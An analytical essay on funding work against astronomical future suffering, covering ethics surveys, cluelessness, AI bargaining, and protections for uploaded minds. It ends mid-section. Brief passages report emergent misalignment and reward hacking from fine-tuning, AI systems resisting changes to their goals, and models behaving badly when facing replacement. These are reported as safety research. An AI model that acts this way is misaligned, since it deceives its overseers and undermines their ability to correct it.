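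Two of the experiments did not support the asymmetry about creating lives. Participants rated how adding one person would affect a world, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. In the first of the two, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08, about equally far from 4.

The results were less symmetrical for large populations. When everyone was happy, participants preferred a population of 10,000 to one of 1,000, but preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. When everyone was unhappy, they always preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The Center for Reducing Suffering infers that people care more about preventing a very large miserable population than about creating a very large happy one. But participants were not asked about populations larger than 10 billion, and some worried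 about overcrowding even though the instructions ruled it out. The median answer for the ideal size of an unhappy civilisation was 100 people, although one would expect zero.

David Reinstein summarised two reviews of this work commissioned by The Unjournal, an organisation that evaluates published research. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, suspected that the wording explained some of the results. Participants had to say how many people must be happy for a world to be positive overall. If the researchers had asked how many must be unhappy for it to be negative, participants might also have wanted a large majority, which would suggest that they give happiness and suffering equal weight. The other, anonymous reviewer noted that fewer than half of the participants in one experiment recognised that two populations had the same total happiness. The reviewer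 also warned that an average of conflicting moral views may not be anyone's actual view.

Other surveys have found more support for putting suffering first. In a 2017 Future of Life Institute poll of 14,866 people, about a third chose minimising suffering as the main aim for a future civilisation, more than chose any other aim. But most respondents chose something else, and choosing an aim doesn't show how much happiness someone would give up for it.

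Tomasik asked 99 people how many extra happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering. About 45% said that no number would. With so few respondents, sampling error alone could move that figure by ten percentage points either way. The figure is also hard to reconcile with another of Caviola's results. Participants who judged single lives, not whole populations, said on average that a life could be worth living with torture-like experiences for a quarter of the time. That average may include a large minority who would refuse any torture, but the difference in wording probably matters too.

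For Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander recruited 1,090 people through Twitter and Tumblr and asked what they would selfishly prefer. In one question, he asked how sure they would need to be of going to heaven to prefer a world with heaven and hell to one where death is the end. About 320 people said they would need to be certain, while 69 would choose the world with heaven and hell even if they were certain to go to hell. Alexander expected the people who feared suffering most in one question to do so in the others, but their answers were only weakly correlated. Several respondents found the questions too vague, and one pointed out that the answer depends on how bad hell is.

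Even if the surveys agreed, a view's popularity wouldn't make it right. Caviola's participants tended to prefer a world with 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable and another 1,000 in nearly as much over a world with only the first 1,000, apparently because the average was slightly better. But they said no when asked in general terms whether adding unhappy people could improve a world in this way. They also chose the larger world less often when told to reflect. In the comments on *The psychology of population ethics*, one of the researchers urged caution about simply accepting lay people's intuitive reactions.

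The Center for Reducing Suffering uses the surveys to argue that a representative democracy would prioritize preventing the worst futures, but it doesn't claim that this would make the priority right. Majorities have been wrong about beings who had no say. The fact that most people buy meat doesn't show that factory farming is acceptable, and support for eternal punishment in a survey doesn't show that anyone deserves it.

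## Whether anything done now can reduce far-future suffering

A donor who thinks simulated hells are possible and gives great weight to extreme suffering still has to find something to fund that makes such hells less likely. That could be impossible if the donor is clueless about a grant's long-run effects.

### Two kinds of cluelessness

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This changes by a few seconds when the two of them pass other people on the way home. Small changes in timing affect which child a couple conceives, so some different people will exist, and one of them might become a murderous dictator. Greaves rejects the idea that such effects fade over time. She also denies that the good and bad ones add up to almost nothing. If 10,000 effects of equal size are each as likely to be good as bad, their total will on average be about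 80 times the size of a single effect, in one direction or the other.

The helper can ignore all this when deciding what to do. Walking on might produce a dictator in the same way, so there is no reason to expect either choice to have worse hidden effects. These effects therefore cancel out in an expected-value calculation, though they won't in reality. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty "simple cluelessness" and considers it harmless.

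Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to think that one act's hidden effects would tend to be much better than another's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets. Saving children from malaria changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Free nets might also make citizens less likely to demand health care from their own governments. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a short reply, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

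A campaign for the rights of digital minds could raise the same difficulty. Suppose it prevents 2 units of suffering if it succeeds and causes 1 unit if it instead provokes a backlash. Funding it then reduces expected suffering if its chance of success is above one in three. If the evidence fits any chance between 20% and 70% equally well, the expected benefit could be anything from −0.4 to +1.1 units.

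Greaves considers a rule for such cases that permits an act unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. Under this rule, the donor may fund the campaign or do nothing. Both options would remain permissible even if the grant were also certain to prevent 0.1 units of suffering, because its expected effect would still range from harm (−0.3) to benefit (+1.2).

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that this rule, combined with the importance of indirect effects, conflicts with many priorities effective altruists have proposed. He concludes that if we take both the long term and our uncertainty seriously, no compelling theory of decision-making supports their usual rankings. Under the rule, the donor could still fund work on s-risks, but might have no reason to prefer it to bednets or to protecting humanity's survival.

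Greaves herself isn't sure how deep the problem goes. People can't precisely weigh the conflicting reasons involved in choosing a career or deciding whether to have children, yet most of them aren't paralysed. Perhaps the donor should settle on a best estimate and act on it, though Mogensen regards this response as naive, according to *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023).

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

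DiGiovanni's guide supplied much of the case for s-risk work, but he has since defended a stronger objection to all such efforts. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that we are unaware of many of the outcomes that matter. Some have never occurred to us. We picture others so vaguely that we can't say how good they are. "Humans settle space", for instance, covers an enormous number of possible histories, some wonderful and some dreadful. His argument has three premises:

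1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh every consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our picture of the consequences is vague enough, we have no reason to expect this, and we shouldn't force ourselves to make a best guess.
3. Our picture is that vague for any two acts we might compare.

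So nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. People can still value honesty and compassion, and these values can guide them even if they know nothing about the total consequences of their acts.

Many people respond that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so we can ignore them. DiGiovanni answers that each new consideration is evidence about the ones we have missed, so we can't assume the missed ones balance out. A commenter replies that we should then correct our estimates in the direction of that evidence. DiGiovanni says the evidence points in several directions, so the overall correction is unclear.

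Other critics point out that people can forecast political events better than chance, so their guesses about the far future may also be better than nothing. But political forecasters can check their predictions against results, whereas nobody has checked a prediction about a civilisation spread across space. DiGiovanni thinks the success of short-term forecasts is weak evidence about our ability to predict the far future, and that we don't know how to weigh it against everything else.

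The third premise is the easiest to challenge because it covers every choice. Some philosophers think certain acts are so obviously better for the world than others that any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni says only that we are "probably" clueless about every comparison. A donor can accept that precise estimates of the far future are worthless without accepting that no two acts can ever be compared. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, an essay written in response, recommends starting from the reasons for and against particular actions instead of estimating their effect on all welfare everywhere.

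What the donor should do depends on where the argument goes wrong. A donor who sets aside all the effects they can't weigh will probably favour present causes, because a bednet still protects a child when we ignore the distant future, while most s-risk work would have little justification left. If the donor instead makes best guesses about those effects, they have to include even the strangest considerations. Neither response favours s-risk work over work on survival, which faces the same objection.

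### Acting before a lock-in, or leaving it to later generations

DiGiovanni explains in his guide that lock-in is a reply to cluelessness only if the outcome depends on what people do now and then lasts. A law to protect digital minds might not last. If it had a 5% chance of repeal in each decade, it would have only about a 0.6% chance of surviving a thousand years.

The goals of a powerful AI system might last longer. The system would evaluate any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already had, so it would usually have reason to resist it. If such a system took control, influencing its design beforehand could have effects for as long as it remained in power.

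In his 2026 post, however, DiGiovanni argues that even when the lock-in is near, we can't reliably tell which outcome is worse or make the better one more likely. People with ordinary human values might fill the galaxy with digital workers, some of them miserable, while a machine with alien goals might need no conscious workers at all. The lock-in argument is more convincing when the possible outcomes are extremely different. A permanent dictatorship that tortures digital minds is worse than a society that protects them, even if we know little else about either.

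Another reply is that the donor could equip later generations, who will know more about digital minds and may see an s-risk coming. The donor could save money for them or pay for research they can use. But these generations would need to share the donor's aims, and they might have less time to act.

Suppose the donor invests $30,000 at 5% a year after inflation. After 50 years it would grow to about $344,000. If there is a 1% chance each year of a lock-in that makes the money useless, the expected useful amount after 50 years is about $208,000. With a 5% chance each year, it is only about $26,500, less than the donor started with. A higher chance of lock-in therefore weakens the case for waiting. DiGiovanni also thinks that preparing our successors faces much the same uncertainty as acting directly, since we don't know how they will use what we leave them.

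### Changing how conflicts are fought

The Center on Long-Term Risk works mainly on targeted projects, which try to block a particular route to an s-risk. One route is conflict between powerful AI systems, in which one side might threaten digital hostages and then carry out the threat. Both sides would often do better with a bargain, but they can fail to reach one if they disagree about who would win.

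A safe Pareto improvement changes how a conflict plays out so that no party does worse than it otherwise would, whatever the original outcome would have been. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve. In this version, Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede, because swerving always gives Player 2 a higher payoff.

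| What the players choose | Original payoffs (Player 1, Player 2) | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players could agree that Player 2 will concede and they will split the 8 points equally. But a player who expects the other to concede hopes to get 5, so will refuse 4.

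Under the safe agreement, each player writes "dare" or "swerve", and both commit in advance to act on the result. If Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 hands over 3 of the 8 points. Player 1 hands over 4 points if both write "swerve", and 5 if only Player 2 writes "dare". If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that both actually dare and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, which gives each player an average of −2 points.

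Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Someone who would have dared in the original game should therefore write "dare". Whatever they write, neither does worse on average and at least one does better, so they can accept the agreement without settling who would have won.

The method works only if there is some unused gain to share. Without the option to concede, the largest total in this game is 6, and every outcome except the crash already reaches it. Making only the crash less harmful would make daring safer, which would change how people play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that insurance-like contracts with outsiders could make safe agreements possible in almost any game where the players aren't just dividing a fixed total.

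The players must also be able to keep their promises, which might be easier for AI systems that can commit themselves through software. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that renegotiate when their default choices would leave both sides worse off than necessary. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores commitments that others can verify afterwards.

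But the payoffs in the table cover only the players' interests, not those of anyone they hold captive, so two dictators could find an agreement that suits them both and leaves their digital hostages in torment. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to an outsider who chooses which game others play. An outsider who cared about the hostages could, in principle, compare the games by how much the hostages would suffer.

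A related proposal is to give an AI system a surrogate goal. Its designers would train it to give as much weight to preventing some harmless event as to protecting the hostages, in the hope that an extortionist would threaten to cause that event instead. If the extortionist carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. The plan would work only if the extortionist believed the new threat was as effective as the old one.

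According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its staff had begun drafting policies to encourage AI companies to build systems that use safe Pareto improvements. They planned to turn these drafts into practical requests in 2026. They were also studying when efforts to promote the method might undermine it.

### Malicious personas in language models

The centre's experimental work is on the personas of language models, the characters the models take on when they answer people. Its staff worry that a powerful AI system with a malicious persona might cause suffering on purpose, whereas most AI failures would produce systems that are indifferent to suffering.

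Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. If the examples show one narrow kind of bad behaviour, the model can become malicious in other situations too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk collaborated on the original paper about it. They later produced it with examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at a task. They also found a case in which it occurred even though none of the training examples showed bad behaviour.

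They then led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model learns to behave badly when told to rather than in general. The developers leave out the instruction when they deploy the model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that this prevented the broader misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

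In experiments unpublished at the time of the review, the centre's staff investigated whether training on certain games makes models spiteful. In a constant-sum game, one player's loss is always the other's gain. A model trained on such games might learn to value its opponent's losses for their own sake, even when hurting others no longer helped it.

This research gives quicker feedback than most s-risk work, because experimenters can train a model and see how it behaves. It is good evidence that malice can arise in current models without anyone intending it. It is much harder to test whether that malice would persist in a much more capable system, and whether such a system would gain enough power to cause an s-risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both did follow-up studies, which suggests that a small group had found something useful, but also that others might have discovered it before long. If the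 centre brought a discovery forward by a year, the donor should count only the benefit of having it a year earlier.

### Broad approaches and how they can backfire

Targeted work is of little use if it addresses the wrong danger. Broad approaches are meant to make many dangers less likely at once, including some nobody has foreseen. They rely on the fact that an s-risk can happen only if the people or machines with most of the power don't care enough to prevent it.

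One broad approach is to promote norms against cruelty and against the idea that making wrongdoers suffer is good in itself. If such norms lasted, they might keep a future government from building a simulated hell for its enemies. But people with other values could campaign in response, and the two sides' efforts might cancel out. Some converts might also become so intent on minimising suffering that they acted recklessly on a mistaken prediction. DiGiovanni recommends raising neglected arguments in a way that open-minded people with many views would welcome, and teaching caution along with concern about suffering.

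Strengthening institutions could reduce s-risks too. Stable democracies make it harder for cruel people to seize power. Political compromise lets a minority who care about powerless beings win some protection for them, and international cooperation reduces the pressure to race ahead with dangerous technology. But stability is valuable only if the institutions are decent or can correct themselves, because it also preserves bad ones. If better institutional design cut a torturing regime's chance of collapse from 20% to 2% per century, the time it would last on average would rise from five centuries to about 50.

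As DiGiovanni reports, Magnus Vinding has argued that widening moral concern to include digital minds and all animals that can suffer might increase future suffering, because people who value more kinds of beings may want to create more of them. Suppose an indifferent civilisation creates a billion digital minds and 10% of them are miserable, while a more caring one creates a trillion and only 0.1% are miserable. The caring civilisation would have a billion miserable minds, compared with 100 million in the indifferent one.

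A classical utilitarian might still prefer the caring civilisation, because nearly all of its members could have good lives. Vinding's argument matters most to donors with suffering-focused views, who are also the most likely to fund s-risk work. These donors could encourage people to value existing beings and also to refuse to create miserable ones.

Trying to make an AI system care about other minds could also make a design mistake more dangerous. Most goals an AI system might have, such as making as many paperclips as possible, have nothing to do with suffering. But a system that designers almost succeed in teaching to care about conscious minds might misunderstand happiness and fill its computers with miserable minds, or a bug might reverse its goal. DiGiovanni cites an accident at OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly. A bug made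 it produce as much of that text as possible.

A nearly successful design could therefore cause more suffering than a complete failure. Suppose extra safety work makes success 1 percentage point more likely, a near miss 0.1 points more likely, and an indifferent AI 1.1 points less likely. If success causes no suffering and an indifferent AI causes 10 units, the work reduces expected suffering only if a near miss would cause less than 110 units. Nobody has good estimates of these figures. DiGiovanni concludes that work on AI alignment isn't reliably good for reducing s-risks, though he accepts that it could give people time to make wiser decisions about space.

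The risk that a project will backfire can make its expected value negative, not just smaller. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it is developing ways to judge when its work on personas and bargaining would be safe to put into practice.

### Neglect, or a shortage of good projects

80,000 Hours counted fewer than 50 people in the field, and the two main organisations' fundraising targets also give some idea of how small it is.

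| Organisation | Target for 2026 | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $400,000 | One to three experimental researchers, one conceptual researcher, a community coordinator, computing and reserves |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | $200,000 | The equivalent of three full-time staff, a larger fellowship and more events |

These are the amounts the organisations hoped to raise, not their total budgets or what they received. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) says that $100,000 would keep its key staff and that all its funding comes from individual donors. A $30,000 donation would provide 15% of the Center's target. GiveWell estimates that malaria medicine saves a life for every $4,000 spent, so the $600,000 that the two organisations wanted could save about 150 lives if spent on that medicine instead.

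A neglected cause is attractive if it has good projects that need money. The persona research is encouraging because a small team produced results that much larger laboratories followed up. The Center for Reducing Suffering also describes work it could expand with more funding, though much of this would recruit and educate people rather than directly reduce a particular risk.

Other evidence suggests that money isn't the only constraint. The Center on Long-Term Risk received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship but hired only four people, partly so that each would have a good mentor. Its executive director left that post in January 2025, and its new research director left in August. It also scaled back its efforts to build a community of researchers. More money could help it hire, but new staff would still need experienced people to train and supervise them.

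Much of the centre's strategic research is unpublished, which makes it hard for donors to judge. There may be good reasons for secrecy, since research on threats could help someone make them. 80,000 Hours says the field is so uncertain that people should understand it well before they pursue substantive goals. For now, most of the work is research and recruiting more researchers.

A donor could reasonably pay for another researcher to look for better projects, even without knowing whether any exist. The case for spending much more is weaker. A grant of $10 million would be about 17 times the two organisations' combined fundraising targets, and neither fundraiser describes projects on that scale.

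## Secure deletion and other protections for uploaded minds

A donor who worries about uploaded minds might prefer to fund secure deletion of the files that store them. The aim in the LessWrong thread was to prevent uploading altogether, which would have meant killing people. If uploads ever exist, a deletion policy would apply to computer files, and it could respect the wishes of the person whose mind each file records.

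### Three policies called deletion

| Policy | What it would allow | Who could endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing stored brain data | A company destroys a scan that nobody has ever run | Almost anyone, if the person scanned agrees |
| Letting an upload end its own run | The upload stops its program and may have its file destroyed | People who value autonomy, and many with suffering-focused views |
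| Deleting an upload without its consent | An owner, court or rescuer destroys a mind that hasn't agreed | People who think only suffering counts, and perhaps others in an extreme emergency |

If a living person asks a company to erase an unused scan, the company seems to have little reason to refuse. The decision is harder once the person has died. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that running an emulation could count as the person's survival, like waking from a coma. On that view, erasing the scan of someone who died hoping to be uploaded would take away their only chance to live again. Someone who thinks an upload is merely a copy would see a smaller loss, but erasing the scan would still break a promise.

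An upload that agreed to work for ten years might want to end its own run if its owner kept it running for 10,000. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* lists proposed rights that include self-determination and freedom from being shut down against one's will. The upload could also stop temporarily, by pausing for a century or leaving instructions about when to wake it. Letting uploads stop gives no support to suicide, because a living person has no saved state to return to and despair often passes with time and help.

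One upload couldn't consent on behalf of its copies. After living apart for a year, 1,000 copies would have had different experiences and might want different things. An exit would do little against a sadist, who would remove the exit from a stolen file. It would mostly protect uploads whose owners were careless or reluctant to let them go.

Deletion without consent has the fewest supporters. Someone who thinks only suffering counts might favour deleting any upload that thieves could reach. Most other people would consider it only for a mind in agony that nobody could rescue or consult. But anyone who can delete a running mind can usually pause it, which stops the pain and leaves time to find out what the mind would want. Deletion would be necessary only if the rescuers could destroy the file but couldn't keep it from the captor.

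### Why deletion is hard to guarantee

Deleting a file on an ordinary computer often removes only the record of where the data are, and the data remain until something overwrites them. Other copies may survive on backup drives. The scanned brain tissue may survive too, and someone could scan it again.

If erasures succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n copies survives is 1 − rⁿ, where r is the probability that each erasure succeeds.

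| Number of copies | If 1 erasure in 1,000 fails | If 1 erasure in 100,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |

If a mind has 1,000 copies and each erasure independently has a 99.9% chance of success, there is still a 63% chance that at least one copy survives and somebody could restore the mind. Failures may instead share a cause. If one program handled all 1,000 erasures and had a 0.1% chance of a fault that made every erasure fail, the chance that any copy survived would be only 0.1%, but a fault would leave all 1,000 copies intact. The average number of surviving copies is one in both cases.

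The calculation covers only copies the owner knows about. If a thief has another, even perfectly erasing every authorised copy will not protect the mind.

Encryption could solve much of the problem with backups. The owner would encrypt every copy so that it could be read only with a secret key, which can be as short as 32 bytes. Destroying the key would make all the backups unreadable, wherever they were. If the key were stored in three places and each erasure were 99.9% reliable, the chance that a copy of the key survived would be about 0.3%, whether there were ten backups or 10,000.

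The owner could also divide the key among five trustees, so that any three, but no fewer, could restore the file. One dishonest trustee couldn't sell the mind, and if three trustees destroyed their parts, nobody could restore it. This arrangement would suit someone who wanted the file kept for now but might later want it deleted.

Encryption has limits, though. An ordinary computer has to unscramble a mind to run it, so a thief who copies it while it's running doesn't need the key. Destroying the owner's key afterwards wouldn't affect the stolen copy. A thief with an encrypted copy could also store it until somebody found a way to break the encryption, even if that took decades, because the mind in the file wouldn't age.

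### The case against deletion

If an upload is a person, deleting its last copy without consent is killing. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. If so, ending one run takes away experience even if an identical copy keeps running. Deletion also prevents any later remedy, such as a court freeing a mistreated upload and giving it centuries of good life in compensation.

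Sandberg (2014) reasoned in *Ethics of brain emulations* that if it would be wrong to switch off a biological person's life support, it would also be wrong to switch off a damaged emulation of that person. MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* quotes his worry that this could leave many emulation "patients" using resources with no realistic hope of a cure. The article treats the idea as absurd and predicts that such dilemmas will never arise. If they did, pausing the patients would save most of these resources, because a stored file needs far less power than a running mind.

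A policy of deletion on request could also help someone hide murder. Suppose an upload has witnessed its owner's crimes. The owner could make 500 copies and pressure each in a slightly different way to ask for deletion. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one request would be over 99%. The owner could then show a court a recording of that one request and delete the upload and all its copies. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent isn't a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it.

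One proposal is to let earlier saved versions of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. A court could adapt this by consulting a version saved before the owner had any reason to interfere. It could also require an independent examiner and a waiting period, during which the upload could choose to be paused. Consulting earlier versions would require somebody to preserve old copies.

### Keeping the file

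Bostrom and Shulman want developers of the most advanced AI systems to store enough information for later generations to revive the systems and give them better lives, which is almost the opposite of secure deletion. Ideally, a developer would save a system's full state at every step, but Bostrom and Shulman expect this to cost too much. The next best choice is to save its final state, or everything needed to reproduce that state exactly, including the trained model and what users typed. They suggest that spending about 0.1% of the budget on this storage might be reasonable, which would be $10,000 for a system that cost $10 million to run.

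Storage could also let developers treat early AI systems fairly without giving up safety precautions. A developer might have to restrict a system because nobody could be sure it was safe, but it could compensate a stored copy once the danger had passed.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) adopts part of this approach. The company promised to keep the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models with significant internal use. Anthropic gave four reasons:

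- In tests, some models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.
- Some users value particular models.
- Researchers can learn from old models.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason.

Three of these reasons would apply even if no model were conscious. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. The company remained uncertain about its models' moral status.

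Keeping a model's weights doesn't preserve the state of each conversation. For an upload, the equivalent would be keeping the original scan but losing everything the upload had experienced since. The promise also doesn't specify who would hold the files if the company failed, which would matter greatly for uploads because creditors might sell the servers to anyone.

In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström argues that Anthropic shouldn't have made this commitment. If developers discovered after release that a model could help someone build biological weapons, keeping its weights would risk theft or escape. A commenter suggests keeping such a model offline in a secure building for a limited period, so that researchers could study it before deleting it.

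Stealing an uploaded mind endangers the mind itself rather than the public, but the choice is still whether to keep the file or delete it. Theft becomes more likely the longer someone keeps the file. Suppose a file has a 20% chance of being revived into a good life and a 1% chance of a life in a simulated hell. Keeping it is worthwhile on balance if the life in hell would be less than 20 times as bad as the good life would be good. Someone with a lexical view, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, would delete the file at almost any odds.

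Reasonable people would choose differently, which is a good argument for letting the person scanned decide. For those who leave no instructions, encrypted storage seems the better default because the trustees can still delete the file later.

### Building minds that don't suffer

Other proposals try to prevent suffering while the mind is running. Under Access Monitor Prevent, proposed by the philosophers Saad and Bradley, developers would create an advanced digital system only if they had good grounds for knowing what it felt. They would then watch it for signs of suffering and keep it out of the states that produce those signs.

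To learn what a digital system feels, Saad and Bradley adapt Chalmers's thought experiment about gradually replacing a person's neurons. They ask whether scientists could in principle turn a human brain into the system this way without changing how it functions. Suppose the person sees a red apple and the finished digital brain would see a green one. The colour must then change at some step. By repeatedly undoing and redoing that step, scientists could make the apple look red, then green, while the person reported no change. Saad and Bradley find this implausible, and conclude that if the digital brain is conscious, its experiences are much like the person's. The signs of suffering that neuroscientists find in people should therefore apply to it too.

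Accurate uploads would probably pass this test, while most systems built by machine learning would fail. Saad and Bradley therefore regard uploading as the safest route to digital minds, whereas the LessWrong thread argues that uploads should never exist. Both could be partly right, because we would understand an upload's pain better than an unfamiliar program's, but someone who stole the upload would also know better how to hurt it.

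They also discuss changing a mind so that even the worst events cause only mild pain. People born unable to feel pain tend to injure themselves and die young, but an upload wouldn't need pain to protect a fragile body. A sadist would gain little from torturing a copy that could feel only mild pain, unless the sadist knew how to reverse the change. Altering someone's mind in this way would require their consent.

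The plan works only where developers follow it, so it would do more to prevent suffering caused by neglect than suffering caused by deliberate cruelty. It would also forbid most current approaches to advanced AI, and companies are unlikely to accept that restriction. Looser versions would permit more systems but give weaker grounds for knowing how those systems feel.

Sandberg offered a simpler rule for animal emulations, a principle of analogy. He argued that we should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he reasoned that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He also proposed giving virtual painkillers to virtual mice. Laboratories could apply the rule without a theory of consciousness and long before anyone emulated a human, but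 they might spend money protecting programs that feel nothing.

### Security and the law

None of this helps a mind whose file is easy to steal. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can keep others from stealing time on their processors, emulation looks comparatively safe, and publishing the methods openly would make it safer still. If computers can't be secured, openness might make things worse. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured openness. They were mainly concerned with catastrophes for human society, but the same security weaknesses would let thieves steal uploads and run them on other people's machines.

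The law could make it a crime to torture a digital mind, to run one without its consent, or to possess a stolen scan. Bostrom and Shulman think pirating a digital mind could amount to kidnapping. They would forbid creating minds that suffer for others' entertainment but allow contented digital actors to play characters in pain. Companies would have strong reasons to obey such laws because a conviction could put them out of business, but a sadist with a private computer would have less to fear.

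Public support for legal protections is uncertain. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin cite a 2021 survey in which only about a third of American adults accepted or leaned towards making sentient AI systems legal persons with protected interests. In a 2023 survey, 57.4% supported welfare standards for such systems. People may favour rules against cruelty without wanting to grant full legal rights, and a ban on torture would not require those rights.

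Even imperfect enforcement could greatly reduce the number of captive copies. In the earlier example, captors duplicated each stolen copy every five years, and the number kept growing because captivity lasted ten years. If the police cut captivity to an average of four years, each copy would lead to only 0.8 others on average, and one theft would produce an average of five captive copies in total (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)).

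### Inspecting private computers

To find captives that quickly, the police would need some way to look inside computers. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, even if it is privately owned. They compare this to the services that protect children from abuse at home.

They suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind. It would have full access to a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked. They acknowledge that cryptography might also make some things easier to hide.

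An inspector that forgets would still need to be accurate. Suppose 10,000 of a billion private computers hold captives. If the inspector detects 99% of those machines and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of innocent ones, it will report 9,900 real cases and about a million false ones. If each report led to a human search, the police would examine the private files of about a hundred innocent people for every criminal they caught.

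Whoever controlled the inspector could abuse it too. A government could add political crimes to the list, and a hacker who took it over would have access to every upload in the country. Inspection also would not help against a regime that ran a simulated hell itself.

If running an upload takes anything like 90 megawatts, as the rough figure for today's processors suggests, governments could limit the intrusion by inspecting only large data centres. With 10,000 data centres and the same rate of false alarms, there would be about ten false reports, few enough for a court to review each one. Inspecting homes would be worth considering only if home computers became able to run human-like minds, and even then a court could require specific grounds for suspicion.

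### A moratorium

Governments could avoid many of these problems by temporarily banning the creation of digital minds. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, as Mogensen and colleagues report. In an earlier argument quoted by Gizmodo, he predicted that the first conscious machines would probably have serious mental deficits, experience those deficits, and have no representative on an ethics committee.

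A moratorium would protect against neglect and cruelty without requiring anyone to inspect finished minds. But it would need a workable way to tell which research risks creating consciousness, and experts disagree about that. If only careful countries obeyed it, less careful ones might build the first digital minds.

Delay has another drawback if Eckersley and Sandberg are right that emulation would broadly be safer sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If computing costs halve every two years, then after a 20-year moratorium a thief could run about 1,000 times as many copies of an upload for the same money. But 20 years might be enough to write good laws and learn how to recognise suffering. A moratorium seems most useful if governments and researchers spend the time on those tasks, and if it ends when they have met stated conditions rather than on a fixed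 date.

Mogensen and colleagues consider this subject relatively neglected and want more specific proposals, including voluntary codes that AI laboratories might accept. For example, a code could commit a laboratory to pause and consult outside experts if a system showed certain signs of consciousness.

### What is worth doing before uploads exist

Most protections for uploads can wait because no human uploads exist. Banks, hospitals and governments already pay for encryption and computer security, so a charity would add little by funding more. A campaign for universal inspection would be premature, and it could also do harm by creating surveillance powers decades before there were any uploads to protect.

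Rules for brain scans and preserved tissue are a better early priority. A brain preserved this year might be scanned in 50 years, when the person can no longer object. A standard consent form could record whether the person permits uploading, who may hold the data, and when to destroy it. A legal scholar could draft the form for a modest sum, but persuading institutions to use it would take longer than writing it. Hospitals and research funders could pay for much of this as part of their usual privacy work.

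Research on recognising suffering has the strongest case for charitable money, because it could protect digital minds of every kind. Mogensen and colleagues call the area neglected and say researchers have few theories of what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant that they could apply to AI systems. Without such a theory, a law against torturing digital minds would be hard to enforce, because inspectors wouldn't know what to look for.

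In 2023, Bostrom and Shulman thought it was too early to call for government regulation. They preferred to build a research field, try out better practices on a small scale, and have each large AI organisation designate someone to consider the interests of digital minds. They expected little regulation without dramatic advances in AI, such as assistants that seemed almost human. AI systems have come much closer to that since, so laws on AI welfare may come sooner than they expected. The timetable for uploads has changed less, so a donor could reasonably wait to fund specialised work on them until someone produces an emulation of a whole mouse brain that passes independent tests.

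## How the options compare when numbers are put in

A donor who puts off funding work on uploads still has to choose between broader work on s-risks, work on survival, and programmes that help people or animals now. A rough calculation can't make that choice, but it can show what the donor would have to believe for s-risk work to do the most good. It needs three inputs:

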